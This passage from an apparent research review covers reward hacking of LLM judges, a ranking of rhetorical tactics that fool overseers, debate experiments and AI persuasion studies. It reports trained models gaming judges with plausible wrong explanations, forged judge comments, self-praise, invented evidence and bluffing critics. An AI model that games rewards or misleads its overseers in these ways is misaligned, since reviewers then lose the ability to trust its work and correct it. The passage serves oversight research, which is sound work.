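In a perturbation test, the rare cue looks about 14 times as powerful as the common one, because it raises acceptance by 72 points instead of 5. But the common cue appears about 50 times as often. The last row gives a fairer comparison, since the judge would have accepted many of the 92 answers anyway, and training reinforces a pattern only if it does better than the alternatives. By this measure, training still reinforces the common cue more than eight times as much. The rare cue would have to appear in about 17 answers to match it.

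Exposure does not predict which pattern will dominate in the end. As the common cue spreads, average acceptance approaches 23% and the common cue loses its advantage. The rare cue would still have a large advantage if the policy kept producing it. Lyu and colleagues found that in three of four runs where the judge more often accepted the pattern that began as the rarer of two, that pattern had by the end of training replaced the one that dominated first.

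The policy exploited these patterns only on hard problems. The training algorithm compares each answer with seven others to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An undeserved reward has little effect on an easy question, because most of the other answers also earn one. On a hard question, it may be the only reward in the group, and it had about 2.6 times as much influence. This is discouraging for scalable oversight, which is meant for tasks that are hard to get right.

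The policy originally produced the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, far too rarely for a natural test, so the researchers first finetuned it to produce them more often. The results are strong evidence that how often a pattern appears matters, but they come from one small policy and from tricks much cruder than a persuasive argument.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a comparison of rhetorical cues, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added the same artificial bonus to a judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each feature separately, once on health questions and once on following instructions.

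Even when the bonus was the same size, the policy took much longer to exploit some features than others. On health questions, it began exploiting blessings after 68 steps and self-praise after 460. It never learned to use blessings on instruction-following tasks or the fixed format on health questions. Features that often appeared in good answers early in training tended to spread sooner, because the policy learned them along with whatever made those answers good.

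Self-praise was the slowest feature to spread, but it did the most damage. After training with a bonus for it, the policy scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 47.4 after the same training without a bonus and 42.8 before any training. A short trial run could therefore miss the most harmful weakness. Because the bonus was artificial, the experiment shows how quickly a policy learns to exploit a weakness, but not how strongly real judges favor self-praise.

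### Training on human approval

Training can also exploit people's approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people check a model's answers from before and after its training. For the reading task, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The table shows the share of wrong answers they accepted.

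| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. On the reading task, they supported wrong answers with invented or selectively quoted evidence and with arguments that were consistent but contained subtle errors. The evaluators spent at least as much time on the later answers, so they had not become careless. In a control that rewarded correct answers directly, the trained models' mistakes misled people far less often.

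Part of this evidence is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of that paper's result may come from major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. In a LessWrong version of the critique, they say they do not question the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

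The criticism weakens the study's evidence about training more than its evidence about people. If the bugs made the training unrealistic, we can't use the study to estimate how often ordinary training produces misleading models. But the evaluators still accepted many more of the later wrong answers, so those answers were more convincing to people, whatever produced them.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. More than 80% of the trained model's responses received the top rating for satisfaction, up 48% from the baseline. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). The increase in weasel words complicates the prediction that training on approval removes hedges. Such training may remove an honest "I'm not sure" while encouraging vague wording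 that is hard to prove wrong.

### Which tactics most endanger oversight

The table ranks the tactics by how much they threaten the use of LLM judges to oversee other models. A tactic ranks higher if it has a large effect on judges, models often use it unprompted, developers cannot easily remove it, and human reviewers would fall for it too. The ranking is an inference from separate experiments. None of the training studies compared these tactics one by one using a real judge's own biases, and most entries for how often models use them are rough estimates.

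| Rank | Tactic | Effect on LLM judges | Unprompted use | Removal | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plausible explanation of a wrong answer | Large for many judges | In most answers that explain themselves | Hard without knowing the right answer | Share the weakness, perhaps less strongly |
| 2 | Confidence where doubt is warranted | Moderate, mainly because judges penalise hedges | Common | Hard, because someone must know which doubts are justified | Share it when they have no reference answer |
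| 3 | Agreement with the user's beliefs | Large in a small test | Common when the user states an opinion | Possible in part, by hiding the opinion from the judge | Share it to some degree |
| 4 | Citations that do not support the claim | Mixed, since recent judges distrust invented sources but often accept the wrong page of a real one | Common in some models | Possible in part, by checking each source | Often reward citations without checking them |
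| 5 | Length and formatting | Varies by judge and task | Very common | Fairly easy to measure and limit | Share it in quick comparisons |
| 6 | Invented authority and self-praise | Usually small in fixed tests, very large after long training | Probably rare | Easy once someone notices | Would probably reject the extreme forms |
| 7 | Emotional appeals | Usually negative | Probably rare in technical answers | Fairly easy for open pleas, harder for tone | Sometimes more easily swayed than models |

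Plausible explanations rank first because they do badly on all four criteria. They also have high exposure, since a policy that explains its work will sometimes produce a convincing mistake by chance.

One countermeasure works well when the judge can solve the problem itself. Zhou required the judge to commit to its own answer before assessing the policy's, and to accept only a match. On school maths, this reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. Merely telling the judge to recompute the answer had not changed the rate. A judge that commits first can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. This limit is of little use if the judge usually fails at the task, and the method needs an answer that can be matched exactly, which a research proposal does not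 have.

Unwarranted confidence comes second because losing honest hedges would also make human review harder. Agreement with the user ranks below it because many oversight tasks, such as checking a proof, don't involve a user's opinion. Citations and length can also have high exposure, but a developer can check a source or count words without solving the task.

Invented authority and self-praise have the least certain place in this ranking. They rank sixth because the result was so crude that reading a handful of answers exposed it. They could rank first if the ranking were based on eventual damage, since one policy used them to win high scores for refusing to answer. They belong near the top in a project where AI systems produce and judge the work and nobody reads a sample.

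## Debate and the human overseer

A judge that reads one answer sees only the case for that answer. Debate adds a second model that is rewarded for showing the judge flaws in the first model's case.

### The claim behind debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, with two equally capable models as debaters and a person or a weaker model as the judge. The proposal rests on the claim that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. If so, the best way to win is to tell the truth, and training models to win should make them more honest.

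An opponent also reduces how much the judge has to check. A judge might miss a wrong sum in a long solution, as one of Wang's judges did, but once a critic points it out, the judge only has to add a few numbers.

The claim could fail if the critic invents errors that the judge believes, or if a wrong argument is so tangled that nobody can explain the flaw in terms the judge can follow.

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. A judge who always accepted the consultant's answer would be right 50% of the time, so consultancy is easy to beat. A harder test is whether judges are more accurate with a debate than on their own.

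### Early experiments

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters argued for three rounds, and a tool marked the quotations that matched the text. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. Model judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time. The human judges were a select group, since the researchers had trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and gave the best explanations.

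The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Model judges became more accurate, because persuasive skill helped the debater with the correct answer more than it helped the opponent. In consultancy, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate. This is the best early evidence that persuasive skill can help a judge when the debater faces an opponent.

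The result depended on the verified quotations, because without them a dishonest debater could have made up a different plot and the judge would have had no way to tell.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested only model judges, but on nine tasks, including maths and science questions where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. It also helped more than letting the judge work alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but otherwise it helped little or not at all. The weakest judge did better alone. More persuasive debaters raised accuracy only slightly. Much of the benefit in the story experiment therefore probably came from the information in the quotations, not from debaters exposing bad arguments.

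The same study looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it believed, which is closer to real use. A lone consultant convinced judges about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When the model faced an opponent, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of the correct ones.

### People and models as judges of debates

Later experiments used human judges who already held beliefs about the subject. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued either both sides of a factual claim or only one. When people started with the right answer and GPT-4o argued only against it, just 49% kept it. The debaters relied mainly on conflicting evidence and rarely on empathy or stories, so the experiment mainly tested whether debate protects people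 from misleading evidence rather than from emotional appeals.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts before and after each kind of help. For the story questions, the "before" figures come from judges who saw only the question and the possible answers.

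| Judges | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, people | 60 → 78 | 60 → 88 |
| Khan and colleagues, models | 48 → 54 | 48 → 76 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people | 61.4 → 60.0 | 63.2 → 70.1 |
| Carro and colleagues, people | 51.3 → 48.8 | 41.3 → 57.6 |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.4 → 76.6 | 85.3 → 78.9 |

The 16-point gain for people in Carro and colleagues' experiment is less impressive than it looks. The judges happened to start well below 50% accuracy, so even random changes of mind would have raised their average. With about 92 judges, a number inferred from the percentages, their final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

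The results also don't show that people are the safer judges. In the Covid experiment, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debate, almost the same as people. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, five commercial models without assigned beliefs ended with accuracies between 79% and 96%, far above people, probably because they already knew many of the answers. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the much smaller Gemma 3 4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%, so it can make a weak judge less accurate. Only the story experiment compared people and models on questions that neither could answer from memory. People did better, but the models date from 2023 or earlier.

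### Training with an opponent

Those experiments did not train the debaters on the judge's verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton et al., 2026) did, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). When a weaker judge alone scored the policy's answers to hard maths problems during training, the policy's accuracy peaked and then fell while its rewards kept rising.

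In the debate version, one policy learned two roles. As "Alice" it wrote a solution, and as "Bob" it wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The policy could reason privately before writing in either role. The judge, which stayed fixed during training, read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes that called the answer correct, and Bob's was the remaining share. If six votes went to Alice, for example, Alice received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

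They tracked the judge's errors with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 if the judge accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, and 0 if its verdicts are unrelated to correctness:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that it rejects. Suppose a policy gives 70 correct and 30 wrong answers, and the judge accepts 65 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The policy's average reward is 0.75 and the MCC is 0.63. If the policy then learns to present its answers more convincingly, the judge might accept 69 correct answers and 25 wrong ones. The reward rises to 0.94, but the MCC falls to 0.29.

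The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) fell steadily during training without an opponent, but stayed stable for much longer with Bob as the opponent. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, and debate kept accuracy near its peak as training continued. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap left by training without debate. The stability matters more than the small gain of two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

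The opponent also suppressed the crudest rhetoric. Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, similar to the forged assessments in Liu and colleagues' experiment. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, Alice did not use these tricks, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

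Bob was not an honest critic, however. Its default instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on votes against Alice. By late in training, it rarely conceded. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over ambiguous wording in the problems.

Some of the stability could be because the policy was slower to learn to exploit the judge, since the researchers used a quarter of the usual learning rate for debate and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Matches between earlier and later versions suggest that both players had largely stopped improving about 40% of the way through the run, which makes this explanation less likely. A longer run would settle the question.

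### When a critic helps

Debate worked only once the word limit stopped Bob from winning through length alone. The researchers think that without such restrictions, debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge by default. They cite a similar experiment in which the policy's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Critics that did not train alongside Alice were no better than no critic.

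The judge's ability also affected the results. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning and limited its response to 50 words, Bob began to bluff, inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply restored accuracy almost to the level of ordinary debate with the stronger judge, although her replies included words in capital letters and accusations. The reply made no difference when the judge could reason normally.

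A critic that can identify the right answer may still fail to convince the judge. In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to reward Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict. Bob improved only slowly, although it could learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones itself. This may be because the judge was too inconsistent or too resistant to changing its verdict.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions that predict when a critic will help. They tested five pairs of a stronger and a weaker model on programming problems and logic puzzles, without training them. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. In three pairs, adding a critic cut the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, compared with letting the answer's author argue unopposed, and the judge rejected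 about as many correct answers with the critic as without it. The other two pairs showed no benefit.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the objections without checking them. It also checked the solution much less often than it did without a critic. Similarly, the judges in Shah and colleagues' experiment stopped relying on good evidence once a faulty register contradicted it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the critic's advantage and the judge's checking always appeared together, so we can't tell which matters more.

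A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further replies added nothing measurable. A developer could therefore start with one critique per answer, after using problems with known solutions to confirm that the critic outperforms the judge and that the judge checks the critic's claims.

### People as targets of AI persuasion

Replacing an LLM judge with a person would not remove the problem of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a model or a person, then rated their agreement again.

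The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare. They moved people's views by 8.3 points, and the models moved them 4.6 points more than that. After the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, the models still led by 4.1 points. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with a model raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

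The advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a typical conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the model was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Groups of persuaders that made more claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People also barely noticed falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up correlated at only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

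Changing someone's political views differs from getting a false result past a reviewer. Policy preferences and donations have no correct answer, so a person who changes their mind hasn't necessarily made a mistake. A reviewer's question often has a correct answer, and the reviewer can rerun a program, look up a source or ask for more time. Finding errors is also the reviewer's job, whereas the people in these experiments gained nothing from catching a false claim and heard only one side. Their changes in attitude mostly faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but a reviewer's mistake does its damage as soon as the approval takes effect.

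We therefore can't estimate from these results how often a model could get a faulty proof approved. The more relevant finding is that people are poor at noticing false claims when many arrive quickly. A reviewer who faces 37 claims and has time to check five has to rely on a general impression for the rest. A word limit like Bob's would reduce this pressure, but it would also leave less room for detail.

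The overseer's prior confidence may also matter. Jones and colleagues found that models were equally persuasive for true and false answers when people had little confidence in their own view, but relatively less persuasive for false answers when people were already confident of the truth. Arguing for the truth also helped models less than it helped human persuaders. This is a concern for debate, which needs the truth to have an advantage when the overseer is unsure. But people in these conversations heard from only one adviser, and adding an opponent might restore the advantage.

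### Mixed panels

Adding judges could help if they make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues found that when groups of people voted after reading a debate, with votes weighted by confidence, they were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before reading it. Discussion did not improve individuals' accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked to one another and 62.2% afterwards.

The effect of discussion among models depended on whether they were copies of the same model. The researchers gave some judges a true background belief and others a false one, then let panels of seven discuss each debate. When all seven were Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied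 personas, so the mix of models may not explain all of the benefit.

In the same study, a person held a discussion with two models. The person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. The experiment provides little evidence about mixed panels, though, because the researchers had assigned each model a side to argue, so the person was in effect hearing more debate rather than conferring with independent judges.

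The Covid experiment allows a rough estimate of the correlation between human and LLM errors when the judges are independent. After debate, people were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%, and they agreed on 67.9% of verdicts. This means both were wrong on about 14% of claims, compared with the 9% expected if their errors were independent, which implies an error correlation of about 0.24. Shi and colleagues found 0.41, but they used different tasks and took their human verdicts from committees of three, which tend to contain less random error than one person's verdict.

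At these rates, when the person and the model agree, they are right about 79% of the time, compared with 70% for either alone. They disagree on the other 32% of claims, and the verdicts alone don't show which one is right. Pairing a person with a model is therefore most useful for choosing which answers need a closer check.

None of these panels faced debaters that had trained against them. Zhou found that errors emerging from training against one judge also fooled judges from other model families. People might fall for some of these errors too. If human verdicts become part of the reward, the policy can also learn to persuade the human judges. That is a reason to use some human reviewers only to test the finished policy.
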